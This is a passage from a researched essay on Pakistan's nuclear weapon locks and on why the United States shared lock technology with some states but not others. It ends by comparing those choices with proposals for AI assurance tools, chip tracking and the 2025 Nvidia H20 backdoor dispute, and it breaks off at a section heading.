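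The Nasr has a short range, so its launchers must be close to the fighting, among conventional units that use a separate communications system and have no say in nuclear decisions. Indian troops could overrun a launcher, or bombing could cut it off from its commanders. A warhead whose parts are stored in three or four places would be of little use there, so Pakistan would have to assemble it early.

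Khan sets out three choices for Pakistan's leaders in such a crisis:

| Choice | Advantage | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Send out assembled weapons and delegate some authority | The weapons are ready and harder to destroy in one strike | A field unit could launch by mistake or without authority |
| Send out the parts and assemble them on orders | No complete weapon that someone could fire or steal | The weapons may not be ready after a surprise attack |
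| Leave the weapons in storage | Peacetime controls stay in force | India may doubt that Pakistan can respond |

He thinks Pakistan is very unlikely to rely on the second. For weapons in the field, he thinks it would probably lean towards "partial pre-delegation", meaning standing instructions that tell the officers holding the weapons what to do if they lose contact with their superiors. Pakistani officials maintain that the National Command Authority will keep control in all conditions. But the 2007 ordinance that gave the Authority a legal basis allowed its chairman to delegate any or all of his powers to the head of the SPD or anyone else he thought suitable.

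In that situation, the locks' value depends on who has the codes. A unit that has instructions to fire but no code cannot fire its weapon if the radio link breaks. If the unit already has the code, the lock still stops a thief but no longer restrains the unit. A better lock would not remove this choice, and Pakistan has not said whether it would give units the codes in advance.

Submarines make the choice harder because one meant to fire at sea has to carry its warheads, so they could no longer be stored separately ashore. Communication with a submerged crew is also difficult. In 2017 Pakistan tested a cruise missile from a submerged platform that stood in for a submarine. When Khan wrote two years later, the navy had not decided whether its submarines would patrol continuously or stay in harbour.

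### The conflict of May 2025

The latest war between India and Pakistan was short, but Indian strikes came close to Pakistan's nuclear forces. After a terrorist attack in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April 2025, India fired conventional missiles at several Pakistani military sites. Kristensen and colleagues inferred from repair contracts that the missiles had hit three air bases and the Sargodha complex, among other sites. The complex lies in and around the Kirana Hills, where underground entrances may lead to stores for weapons and missiles. Local videos appeared to show an explosion in the hills, but India denied targeting them.

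Pakistan's prime minister reportedly called a meeting of the National Command Authority on 10 May. The defence minister first played the meeting down, then said it had never happened. The SPD has not disclosed whether it moved or assembled any weapons. If Pakistani officers concluded that India is willing to strike near their weapon stores, they have more reason to move the weapons out early in the next crisis. Control of the weapons would then depend more on the locks and the crews' discipline.

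In a study that Kristensen and colleagues quote, the American political scientist Christopher Clary found less open nuclear signalling in the conflict than in many earlier crises. He still considers South Asia one of the most likely places for a nuclear war.

### The arsenal and its commanders in 2026

Kristensen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that Pakistan had about 170 warheads, the same as in 2023, and that it could have around 200 by the late 2020s. They are less confident in this figure than in those for most other nuclear states, because Pakistan publishes so little. In 2007, Luongo and Salik cited an estimate that Pakistan had enough material for about 60. Pakistan may therefore have almost three times as many weapons to guard as it had when Kidwai confirmed the locks.

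The command over them has also changed. Until November 2025 the SPD worked under the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, who coordinated the army, navy and air force. The 27th Amendment to the constitution then abolished his post. It also made the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, Chief of Defence Forces, and led to a new four-star post, Commander of the National Strategic Command, to oversee the nuclear forces.

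The new post stayed empty for about eight months after the last chairman retired on 27 November 2025. The prime minister appointed General Aamer Raza in July 2026 (Geo News, *PM appoints Gen Aamer Raza as Commander National Strategic Command*, 2026). By law the commander must be a serving army general, and the prime minister chooses him on Munir's recommendation. Raza has served in neither the SPD nor the army's strategic missile command, according to Zee News' *After Asim Munir, who is Gen Syed Aamer Raza?*. Banerji (2026), a former Indian intelligence official, writes in the column *Pakistan Names New Nuclear Command Chief* that the heads of both would report to Raza.

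On 20 August 2026 the National Assembly amended the nuclear law, the National Command Authority Act, to name the army chief and Chief of Defence Forces wherever it had named the joint-chiefs chairman, according to The Express Tribune's *NA passes Defence Forces Act 2026, amendments to National Command Authority Act* (2026). The opposition boycotted the vote after complaining that it had not had time to read the bills. A second law passed that day gave Munir operational command of all three services.

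The prime minister still chairs the Authority, which keeps the final say over nuclear use. An article in Asia Times argues that command therefore remains as centralised as before. A critic in South Asian Voices, an online magazine, replies that civilian oversight is weaker even though the Authority still formally exists. The change is partly formal. The Indian Express' *Pakistan grants Army chief unprecedented legal power over all armed forces* reports that no officer from outside the army had held the chairman's post since 1997, and Khan wrote in 2019 that the military had effectively controlled the programme since 1977.

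The new single chain of command makes it less likely that rival generals will compete for the weapons in an upheaval, which Todd Sechser feared after the 1999 coup. But it also increases the risk that the two-person rule will fail. That rule works best when each person is free to refuse, and an officer may find it harder to refuse if his career depends on the man giving the order. A coded lock does not reduce this risk, because it stops only people who do not have the code.

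### Where the assessments differ

Khan calls Pakistan's command system "robust and efficient in peacetime" but expects trouble once the weapons leave storage. He draws on Clary's 2005 master's thesis. By Khan's account, Clary argued that Pakistani leaders facing an Indian invasion would probably put "always" ahead of "never" and accept a higher risk of misuse.

The Congressional Research Service noted in 2016 that American and Pakistani officials had confidence in Pakistan's nuclear controls, but warned that continued political instability could weaken them. In October 2022, President Biden called Pakistan "one of the most dangerous nations in the world" and spoke of a lack of cohesion. Pakistan rejected the remark.

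Kristensen and colleagues think the US government's view of Pakistan's arsenal shifted from confidence to concern over about fifteen years, largely because of its battlefield nuclear weapons. But the Defense Intelligence Agency stopped expressing concern publicly in the late 2010s.

These judgments conflict less than they seem to. Most of the praise is for guards and procedures in peacetime, while most of the alarm is about war or political collapse, and a country can do well on the first and badly on the second. Khan and Clary seem the most useful guides because they address both. But their readers, like everyone else outside the SPD, cannot check what they are told about the locks.

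### What doing without foreign devices cost

The main drawback of Pakistan building its own locks was probably the delay. If Mubarakmand was right, Pakistan had locks on all its warheads by 2004. They may not have been ready during the ten-month military standoff with India in 2001 and 2002, when Pakistan was most likely to need them.

Under the invented figures used earlier, a year with no lock adds 0.09 percentage points to the risk of unauthorised use compared with a year with an American lock, and a year with the home-made lock adds 0.02. One year of waiting therefore adds as much risk as four and a half years with the home-made lock. The real added risk was probably lower, because Pakistan kept its weapons in pieces. Pakistan's own reluctance may even have added no risk, since Washington had ruled out a transfer.

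By building its own locks, Pakistan also lost a chance to make its claims about them more credible. An American supplier would have known how good the lock was, even if it could not check that Pakistan had fitted it. Because Pakistan's own design is secret, foreign governments don't know how good its locks are or whether they have been fitted.

In return, Pakistan kept its freedom to change the arsenal. The Nasr appeared in 2011, and the United States feared that such weapons would make nuclear war more likely. Because Pakistan relied on its own engineers, it did not have to ask Washington for a lock to fit a warhead that Washington did not want it to build.

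### Why the lack of a known theft settles little

Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a Pakistani nuclear weapon in the 28 years since the 1998 tests, but that would be the most likely outcome even if security were fairly poor. If the chance of a theft were 1 per cent a year, which would be alarming for a nuclear arsenal, the chance of 28 years without one would still be about 75 per cent. If the risk were ten times smaller, that chance would be about 97 per cent. Someone who began by thinking the two risks equally likely should now think the smaller one only 56 per cent likely.

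The record also comes mostly from easier conditions. If Pakistani officials have described their practice correctly, the weapons spent nearly all of those years disassembled in guarded stores. A quiet record in storage is weak evidence of how well the controls would work in a Nasr unit near the front that has lost contact with headquarters.

Some losses might also go unnoticed, because bomb material is easier to lose track of than a warhead, which would be hard to overlook. Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate that Pakistan had about 5,300 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium at the start of 2024. An accounting error of 0.3 per cent would be about 16 kilograms, roughly the amount in one simple warhead. The SPD would also have strong reasons to keep quiet about a theft it discovered, and the A. Q. Khan affair shows how long such losses can stay hidden.

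## Why could the United States share such technology with France, the Soviet Union and Russia?

None of the three is known to have received a finished American lock. The United States told the Soviet Union how a PAL works in principle, and American scientists commented on ideas the French had worked out themselves. Later, American engineers helped Russians build a system for monitoring warhead containers. In all three cases the recipient made its own hardware. China also asked for help with PALs, but the United States refused.

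In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding explains this pattern by how complex the technology is and how well the two sides' engineers know one another. His theory accounts for the other cases fairly well. It also fits Pakistan, but so do several rival explanations.

### Why a complex lock is harder to share

Ding argues that one state can share a simple safety device with another by sharing only the idea behind it. An engineer who learns that a coded switch can keep a weapon's arming circuits disconnected can design such a switch without seeing an American one. A complex device tied into the whole weapon also requires tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pass on by working together and cannot fully write down.

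The protective skin around a modern PAL, for example, has to wreck the weapon if a thief drills into it, but not if a truck hits a pothole or a storage site gets very cold. Engineers presumably learn where to set that limit from years of failed tests and false alarms, and their drawings would record only part of what they learned. Adapting the skin to the recipient's warhead would also mean discussing that warhead, which governments are unlikely to allow unless their engineers have dealt with each other long enough to know what they can ask.

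In Ding's account, whether a supplier can share a device depends on how complex the device is and how strong the contact is between the two sides' engineers. A supplier can share a simple device without much contact, but needs strong contact to share a complex one.

He compares four cases and draws on 20 interviews, including those with Neil Joeck and Feroz Hassan Khan about Pakistan. Interviews suit a subject on which governments keep most documents secret, although interviewees were often recalling events from long ago. Four cases are also very few for this comparison, because two variables with two values each already make four combinations, and the countries also differed in their legal status and their relations with Washington.

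### Telling Moscow the idea

The United States disclosed the PAL concept to the Soviet Union in 1962 and 1963, almost as soon as it began buying the locks for its own weapons. It used a public speech, a meeting in Chicago and a conference of Pugwash, a network in which scientists from rival countries discuss the dangers of war. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 happened in the same period, so this kind of sharing can hardly have required the two governments to trust each other.

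Washington gave up little and stood to gain, because a Soviet officer who fired without orders could have started a war that destroyed American cities. The disclosure may also have reassured Moscow about NATO by showing that German pilots could not use the American bombs on their aircraft without a code.

Soviet officers had no reason to fear a kill switch, because they received no device. They could take the principle and build whatever locks they liked. But this meant the United States could not tell whether they had used the idea or how good their locks were.

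The idea behind the PAL was most useful to other countries when it was new. By 2001 it had been public for almost forty years, and the secrets the United States still kept were mostly about the harder parts, such as how to stop a skilled thief from bypassing the lock.

### Yes-or-no answers for France

In the 1970s American scientists gave France "negative guidance", saying only whether French ideas were on the right track. Such short answers can convey a lot. If each answer ruled out half of the remaining possibilities, ten answers would identify one design out of 1,024. Real questions are rarely so well chosen, and only a recipient with capable engineers would know what to ask. But a team with three plausible designs and the money to test only one could save years by learning that two of them would not work.

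The method protects the supplier's secrets better than the recipient's. The Americans could withhold their drawings, but the French had to explain what they were planning, and their questions would have shown what they did not yet understand. France was an ally and could probably accept this. The SPD would have found it much harder to accept because, according to Khan, it objected to American questions about Pakistan's warheads.

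The adviser might also lie, and a false "no" could steer the recipient's engineers away from a sound design. But the engineers would still build and test the device themselves, so bad advice would be easier to detect than a function hidden in a finished lock.

France does not fit neatly with Ding's theory, because negative guidance can transfer some knowledge of a complex weapon without the two sides building anything together. The French case is also weak evidence about how to treat a rival, because the alliance could explain American help just as well as contact between scientists could.

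### How the Russians came to build TOBOS

Cooperation with Russia went further under the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement, which ran from 1994 to 2007. In *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement*, Hecker (2023) collected the memories of Americans and Russians who started it. Siegfried Hecker directed the Los Alamos laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and promoted the exchange himself, so he is well informed but not neutral.

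The work began in November 1991, a month before the Soviet Union broke up, when a delegation led by Viktor Mikhailov, later Russia's atomic energy minister, came to Washington. Mikhailov wanted equipment for nuclear emergencies and containers for storing plutonium. Congress was then passing the law that allowed the United States to help safely transport, store and dismantle Soviet weapons.

In 1992 Sandia, the laboratory that later trained Pakistan's nuclear guards, developed a container that could protect the plutonium cores of Russian warheads in an accident. Even this work required delicate conversations, because the designers had to know how large the cores were and how much heat they gave off. Russian specialists came to Sandia that December to review the first impact and fire tests. On the same trip they asked to discuss problems in dismantling warheads, a more sensitive subject.

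Washington was slow to answer, so the laboratories started on their own. Roger Hagengruber, a vice-president of Sandia, set aside $1 million for joint work, and the State Department approved seminars with the Russians. In July 1993 six Americans met about 30 Russian specialists in Ekaterinburg. By the end of September the two sides had 40 projects under way, worth $500,000 in all, and the Americans had dealt with several hundred Russian nuclear specialists. The projects averaged $12,500 each, small enough to fail without embarrassing anyone, and they let the engineers find out whether the other side kept its word.

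These relationships later made possible the work on TOBOS, a system for monitoring containers that hold nuclear warheads. By Ding's account, the Russians would not have accepted an American-made unit, so American engineers helped them build their own. The Russian institute VNIIA wrote a conference paper, *Russian technologies to provide security and monitoring of NW containers during transportation* (2005), which Sandia issued. Sandia and VNIIA also developed plans for monitoring stored warheads, with a demonstration site in Moscow where both sides could test Russian-made equipment.

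This arrangement addressed the suspicion by having the Russians build the device. If Russian engineers choose the parts, write the software and assemble the unit, an American supplier cannot slip in a transmitter. American advice could still contain a deliberate weakness, as Crypto AG's ciphers did. But the Russians would have understood their own design well enough to look for one, and they could reject any suggestion they did not understand.

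However, TOBOS monitors a container and is not a lock inside a warhead. A rigged monitor might have revealed where a Russian warhead was, but it could not have stopped the warhead from working. The Russian case therefore shows that two states can get around the fear of a beacon, but it is weaker evidence about the fear of a kill switch. The contrast with Pakistan is also less sharp than it first seems, because much of the American help to both countries involved nothing inside the weapon. The larger difference is that the Russians helped develop the technology, while Pakistan received equipment and did not say where it went.

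The Russians had their own reasons to take part. Rady Ilkaev, of the Russian counterpart to Los Alamos, recalled that after the Chernobyl disaster most Russian weapons specialists wanted technical safeguards that depended less on people following rules. They knew the Americans were ahead. Lev Ryabev, a senior official in the atomic ministry, told Hecker that cooperation that benefited only one side would have aroused suspicion.

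Hagengruber thought the work went well until government agencies became more involved, wasted money and damaged the relationships. He also blamed companies and former officials who tried to profit from the programme. He thought they gave the Russian security service grounds to take a harder line on foreign visitors.

### Two decades of contact with China

American and Chinese weapons scientists also got to know each other, but China received no PALs. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, traces the contact to July 1978, when Harold Agnew, then director of Los Alamos, hosted a Chinese scientific delegation there. One member was Yang Fujia, a physicist with little-known ties to China's weapons programme, who later invited Agnew to China.

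Agnew agreed to a second visit only if he could see Lop Nur, the Chinese nuclear test site. In 1982 he became the first Westerner to go there. His hosts let him walk through the tunnels and take home pieces of rock, which Los Alamos analysed. They also asked for help with PALs, and Agnew carried the request to Washington. The Department of Energy refused, saying that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it.

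That was a doubtful reading of the treaty, whose ban on assisting non-nuclear-weapon states did not cover China. Officials may have meant the separate ban on transferring control over nuclear weapons, but a lock whose codes China held would have given China no control it did not already have. The refusal suggests that officials sometimes cited the treaty to turn down requests they disliked for other reasons. The newspaper article that Lewis reproduced mentions one such reason for the Clinton years, the fear of revealing too much about American weapons.

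The visits continued all the same. In June 1988 Yang brought five scientists from the weapons programme to Los Alamos, including Yu Min, known as the father of China's hydrogen bomb. In 1990 five Americans visited Lop Nur and other weapons sites. Only two of them were weapons scientists in the full sense, and the other three worked on foreign intelligence. Their Chinese hosts knew this and evidently thought the contact was worth the exposure.

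On his own trips in 1994, Hecker found security at a civilian nuclear institute in Beijing lax or absent. He and his colleagues concluded that China relied on strict procedures to keep its warheads safe, because the designs apparently lacked some basic protections. For example, American warheads are designed to produce no significant nuclear yield if the conventional explosive around the core accidentally goes off at a single point, but Chinese warheads apparently were not. The Los Alamos team also thought that Russia might by then have helped China with PALs. If so, the American refusal had not kept the technology from China.

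Chinese scientists were interested in working on weapon safety, and Hecker proposed starting with basic research and building up to it. The State Department approved an exchange in July 1994 but limited it to nonproliferation and safeguards, meaning the measurement and accounting used to detect missing nuclear material. A committee from six parts of the government supervised the laboratories. Hecker writes that most of Washington was worried about Chinese spying and China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

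The exchange provided useful but basic help. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating how to combine technologies into one system for protecting nuclear material. They held the demonstration at a civilian institute, and Los Alamos had by then lost its close ties with the Chinese weapons designers.

The Cox report of 1999 ended the exchange between the weapons laboratories. In it, a House committee led by Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. A government panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets by espionage, but thought China had more likely used them to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel wanted the government to weigh the risks of scientific contact against its possible value for weapon safety and command and control. According to Hecker,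 Congress and the administration ignored this advice.

Attempts to revive the contact failed over the wording of a letter. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's weapons research, wanted the United States to state in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, favoured resuming contact but could get Washington to agree only that the cooperation had been legal. Hecker's Chinese colleagues told him that the report had humiliated them, because even friends and relatives believed their achievements were stolen. Some cooperation with civilian institutes resumed, including work to secure radioactive material near venues for the 2008 Beijing Olympics, but the weapons scientists mostly stayed away.

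### Whether contact creates trust or depends on it

China and Russia are the most useful pair for testing Ding's theory. Both were recognised nuclear-weapon states with weapons scientists who wanted to cooperate, but American contact with Russia was much denser. The Americans dealt with several hundred Russian specialists in little more than a year, while only five Chinese scientists completed long safeguards visits to American laboratories in the decade to July 1994. These figures count different things, but they support Ding's view that the relationship with Russia was stronger. It is important to measure contact separately from its result, because otherwise one could call any contact that failed to produce a transfer "weak", and the theory could never be wrong.

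The harder objection is that strong contact may result from political trust. The engineers' meetings would then be a sign that two governments were getting on well, not the reason they could share technology.

The history of the Russian exchange supports both views. The laboratories began joint work before any formal agreement on warhead safety, while many American officials still regarded Russia as an enemy, so personal contact seems to have helped advance policy. *The Human Dimension* (Kassianova and Hecker, 2023) calls the trust between individuals an integral part of the cooperation. But the work started only when the Soviet Union was collapsing and Congress had decided to help secure its weapons. Ilkaev partly credited the two countries' top leaders, who approved the collaboration and spared the scientists most of the bureaucratic trouble. Sandia's director had earlier declined a trip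 to Russia because the political risk at home seemed too high.

In China's case, politics clearly outweighed about twenty years of acquaintance between scientists. Washington narrowed the exchange in 1994, a congressional report led to its end in 1999, and the Bush administration would not write the sentence that might have restored it. Contact between scientists seems to help governments do more once they have decided to cooperate, but it cannot keep an exchange going when governments want it to stop.

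RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes from the history of PALs that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. The Russian exchange supports this much better than the disclosures of 1962 and 1963 do, because the idea the United States shared in those years was simple enough to explain in a speech.

### Why Pakistan cannot settle the question

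Pakistan had few known contacts with American weapons engineers before 2001, and it received no locks, as Ding's theory predicts. But American officials also believed a transfer was illegal, and Pakistan suspected a trap. Any one of these three factors could have been enough to prevent a transfer.

| Recipient | What the United States shared | Did the treaty's ban on assisting new nuclear states apply? | Contact between weapons engineers |
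|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1962–63 | The idea of the PAL | No, the treaty did not exist yet | Little |
| France, 1970s | Comments on French ideas | No | Some, between allies |
| China, 1980s and 1990s | Basic site security, no PALs | No, although officials cited the treaty | Regular visits, little joint engineering |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Help with Russian-made container monitoring | No | Extensive |
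| Pakistan, after 2001 | Site security, no PALs | Yes, as American officials read it | Little before 2001 |

Ding can use his comparison to answer each of the rival explanations. Against the legal one, he can point to China, which did not get PALs even though the ban on assisting new nuclear states did not cover it. China's case shows that Washington could refuse for other reasons, but not that the law was unimportant for Pakistan, where the legal case against sharing was stronger and officials cited it repeatedly.

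TOBOS is his counterexample to the kill-switch explanation. The Russians also distrusted American hardware, but the engineers found a form of help the Russians would accept. So suspicion need not end cooperation if the two sides know each other well enough to design around it. But TOBOS sat outside the warhead, so the same approach might not have worked for a lock.

Washington shared the PAL concept with the Soviet Union, its main enemy, at one of the worst moments of the Cold War, so sharing does not always require friendly relations. This helps answer the objection about political trust, but only for simple technology. For complex technology, the theory relies on the Russian case, where contact and political goodwill grew at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

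Khan's recollection that the Americans asked for the warhead designs is the most direct evidence that complexity mattered in Pakistan, because the theory predicts that a transfer between strangers will fail at that point. Yet Khan also says that Pakistan wanted only the general concept, which should have been easy to share without any contact. If Washington withheld even that, law or politics explains the refusal better than complexity does. Pakistan fits the theory better if American experts did quietly explain the concept, but this remains unconfirmed.

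Later contact, through Sandia's training and the meetings with the SPD's leaders, is not a test either, because Pakistan soon said it had its own locks. The training also began after Pakistan had sided with Washington against the Taliban, so here too contact followed a political decision.

No published evidence shows that anyone offered Pakistan the arrangement the Russians accepted, in which Pakistani engineers would have built the device and decided what to ask the Americans. The lawyers might have forbidden that too, since the treaty bans assistance as well as transfers. But Pakistan's distrust of American locks does not show that it would have refused help building its own.

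## Would AI assurance tools meet the same suspicion?

A wary state would probably suspect any foreign tool that runs inside its AI systems, and would worry much less about written standards or tests that its own engineers run. China has accused an American company of selling it AI chips that someone abroad could track and shut down, but China published no technical evidence. Software is easier to inspect than a sealed nuclear lock, but some assurance tools contain trained AI models, and nobody has a general method for proving that such a model has no backdoor.

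### Proposals for a PAL for AI

Jason Matheny, who later became head of RAND, has called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". He also sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the President. In a January 2021 draft of its final report, the commission proposed research on ways to stop unauthorised people from using or reprogramming AI-enabled weapons. The United States could share these methods with Russia and China "if appropriate", so that neither country lost control of such weapons or let them spread.

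The commission's online summary of the finished chapter, NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, keeps the call for research but does not mention sharing the results. A footnote in the draft cites the PAL as the precedent and dates its disclosure to the Soviet Union to the 1970s, about ten years later than Jeffrey Ding does. But even the draft expresses doubt, in the same footnote, that AI has an equivalent technology that lowers the risk of unauthorised or accidental escalation without also making the weapon perform much better.

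A PAL meets that condition because a lock adds nothing to a bomb's power, but much work on AI safety does not. If American engineers taught a rival how to keep an autonomous drone from mistaking a bus for a tank, the drone would kill fewer civilians, but it would also waste fewer missiles, and its commanders would have more reason to use it. RAND has the same concern about helping China make its AI safer, and suggests that the American and Chinese governments may do better to discuss risk-management protocols and incident reporting than technical matters.

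AI also differs from a warhead because a trained model is a file. A thief can copy it and take as long as they like trying to remove any software lock. A lock in the chips is harder to escape, because a large model needs many specialised chips to run. The closest AI equivalent of a PAL would therefore probably be in the hardware, where a recipient has most reason to fear a kill switch.

### How far each tool reaches into the recipient's system

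| Tool | What the recipient lets in | What a dishonest supplier could do |
|---|---|---|
| Written standards | A document | Recommend a weak method or leave out a danger |
| Test suites that the recipient runs | Questions and scoring software, which can stay on an isolated computer | Leave gaps in the tests, or hide code that copies the results if the computer is online |
| Monitoring software in a deployed system | A program that reads what goes into and comes out of the AI system | Send that information home, or ignore certain kinds of misuse |
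| Locks in chips or weapons | A part without which the system will not run | Disable the system or reveal where it is |

Pakistan's choices after 2001 roughly followed this order. It accepted training and fencing, and was least likely to accept a foreign part inside a warhead.

Even a written standard can arouse suspicion. In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, published four methods for generating the random numbers that encryption needs. A year later two researchers at Microsoft showed that whoever had chosen certain constants in one method could hold a secret key for predicting its output. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 suggested that the National Security Agency was responsible for the weakness, and NIST withdrew the method in 2014. But the researchers could find the weakness because the standard was public, and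 a wary government could use one of the other three methods.

A test suite also leaves the recipient in control. The recipient's engineers can run the tests on a computer with no outside connection, keep the scores to themselves and wipe the machine afterwards. A monitor needs longer-lasting access. If an AI system sorts intelligence reports, a monitor checking for misuse will have to read some of those reports. It will also need updates as people find new ways to misuse AI, and the recipient will have to inspect the new foreign code in each one. A state that fitted a PAL and kept its own codes would have to let the supplier back in only for repairs.

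A state that will not show a rival its weapons' code is unlikely to run the rival's monitoring tool alongside that code. In its draft, the commission judged that inspectors could verify a ban on autonomous weapons only with short-notice access to the weapons' code, and that states would probably refuse because this would endanger the security of their systems. The commission suggested that AI-enabled weapons could instead keep tamper-evident records of their actions, which inspectors could check if they suspected a violation.

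The harm a failure could do matters as well as how deeply the tool reaches into the system. A government could reasonably accept a foreign monitor on a chatbot that answers tax questions, since it could switch the chatbot off and lose little. It might refuse even a foreign test suite for software that selects military targets, if running the tests meant discussing the results with the supplier.

### China's summons of Nvidia

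The closest recent parallel involves Nvidia, the American company that leads the AI chip market. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China to comply with American export limits on more powerful chips, and had only just persuaded Washington to lift a ban on selling it.

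The regulator's grounds were that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia had "mature tracking and location and remote shutdown technologies", according to its statement, quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025). The regulator did not name the experts or describe any test of an H20, and it asked Nvidia to supply the supporting material. No circuit, code or measurement showing a backdoor in the chip appears to have become public since.

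A summons is not usually a penalty in Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), a newsletter article that translates the statement. But it could lead to a formal security review. Micron, an American maker of memory chips, failed one in May 2023, and some operators of important Chinese infrastructure then had to remove its products.

China's Ministry of State Security had voiced the suspicion before the regulator did. On 21 July it warned that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips, devices and software and use them to control equipment remotely. It suggested that people in the most sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems. Two days later, the White House published an AI plan that proposed using "new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced chips out of hostile countries. A Chinese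 official could easily take the word "existing" as an admission that the chips already had such features.

Beijing also had commercial reasons to discourage purchases. Two members of the American cabinet had said publicly that the H20 was not an advanced chip and that selling it could slow the growth of Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism about the chip rose sharply after these remarks. The regulator may have feared a backdoor, wanted to help Huawei, or sought an advantage in the trade talks then under way. A supplier of assurance tools would face the same uncertainty about a government's motives, because a government can cite the risk of a backdoor whether or not it believes there is one.

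Nvidia denied the charge at once. Its spokesperson said its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them", according to the Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). A few days later the company's chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which was also aimed at American politicians who wanted such controls.

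Reber argued that criminals and hostile states would try to take over any secret switch. He cited the Clipper chip of 1993, an American encryption chip designed so that the government kept copies of the keys and could read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government's access made people trust it less. Reber accepted software that customers knowingly install to monitor their own chips, but called a switch wired into the hardware "a permanent flaw beyond user control".

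The argument is sound, but a company with something to hide would have issued the same denial, and buyers of security equipment had already learned from Crypto AG that a supplier's assurances may be unreliable. Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported from unnamed sources that American authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought might be diverted to China. The trackers were in the packaging or the servers, so they show that the United States was willing to hide trackers in chip shipments, but not that the chips themselves contain a beacon.

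### The American plan to verify where chips are

The lawmakers the regulator had in mind introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill is meant to catch smugglers who buy advanced chips legally in one country and send them on to China. It would require chipmakers to check where their chips are and tell the government if they suspect a prohibited user has them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to check: inspecting the buyer's buildings, accepting the company's written assurance, or having the chip send a signal.

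Timing a signal gives a chip's rough location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The true limit is lower, because signals travel more slowly in cables and the chip needs time to reply. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, since congestion could have caused the delay.

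A beacon in a PAL would have had trouble getting a signal out of a bunker. Most AI chips sit in data centres with plenty of power and a fast connection, so they could report their location or respond to a command to stop far more easily. China's armed forces could run their chips on an isolated network, and the supplier would then learn only that the chips had stopped reporting. Commercial data centres could not easily isolate their chips, because customers reach those centres over the internet.

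Accounts differ on whether the bill would also allow a kill switch. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, which reposts a press report from August 2025, says the bill leaves room for later measures such as remote shutdown. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, says the bill provides only for locating chips, not disabling them. Both can be right if the bill requires location checks now and lets the government consider further measures later.

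Nvidia's own position shifted. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres, and confirmed that the software could tell which country a chip was in. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, still called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But that November Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked it to confirm his account.

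If Foster is right, the Chinese regulator was correct that tracking was technically feasible, but that does not mean Nvidia had hidden a tracker in the H20. Almost any maker of complex chips could build in a tracker, just as any maker of PALs could have built in a kill switch. A state that treats this ability as proof would have to reject all foreign chips.

In July 2026 supporters moved to add the bill and two others on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that by 11 November the Senate's version contained all three, but the White House had not endorsed them. Support grew that month after reports about the relationship between Nvidia's chief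 executive, Jensen Huang, and an executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore that American prosecutors are investigating over alleged chip smuggling. Huang resigned on 12 November. Megaspeed says it obeys the export laws.

At the end of November Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking technology, according to *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report in The Standard. These customers will know about the tracking, so it is not a backdoor. But it is no longer quite the optional software that Reber defended in 2025, because they have to accept it to get the chips.

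The bill was still not law on 3 December 2026. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes the head of an AI safety advocacy group, who put the chance of at least a couple of the chip measures passing as high as 65 per cent. Nvidia said in August that its sales to Chinese data centres were near zero, so for now China has little direct stake in the features of new Nvidia chips.

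Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require every advanced chip to verify a licence before it could operate. That would be closer to a PAL than anything in the current bill. If an American authority issued the licences, Beijing would face an openly declared kill switch, because the authority could block the use of chips in other countries, as Washington could block the use of the weapons on its NATO allies' aircraft.

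Chip tracking is an imperfect parallel to an offer of assurance tools. The United States wants to track chips to keep them out of China, so China gains nothing from the measure, whereas a tool for preventing accidents would benefit the country that installed it. But the same circuits that show a chip is not in China could also help verify a future agreement on how states use AI, and Chinese officials already associate those circuits with American export controls.

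### What reading the source code can settle

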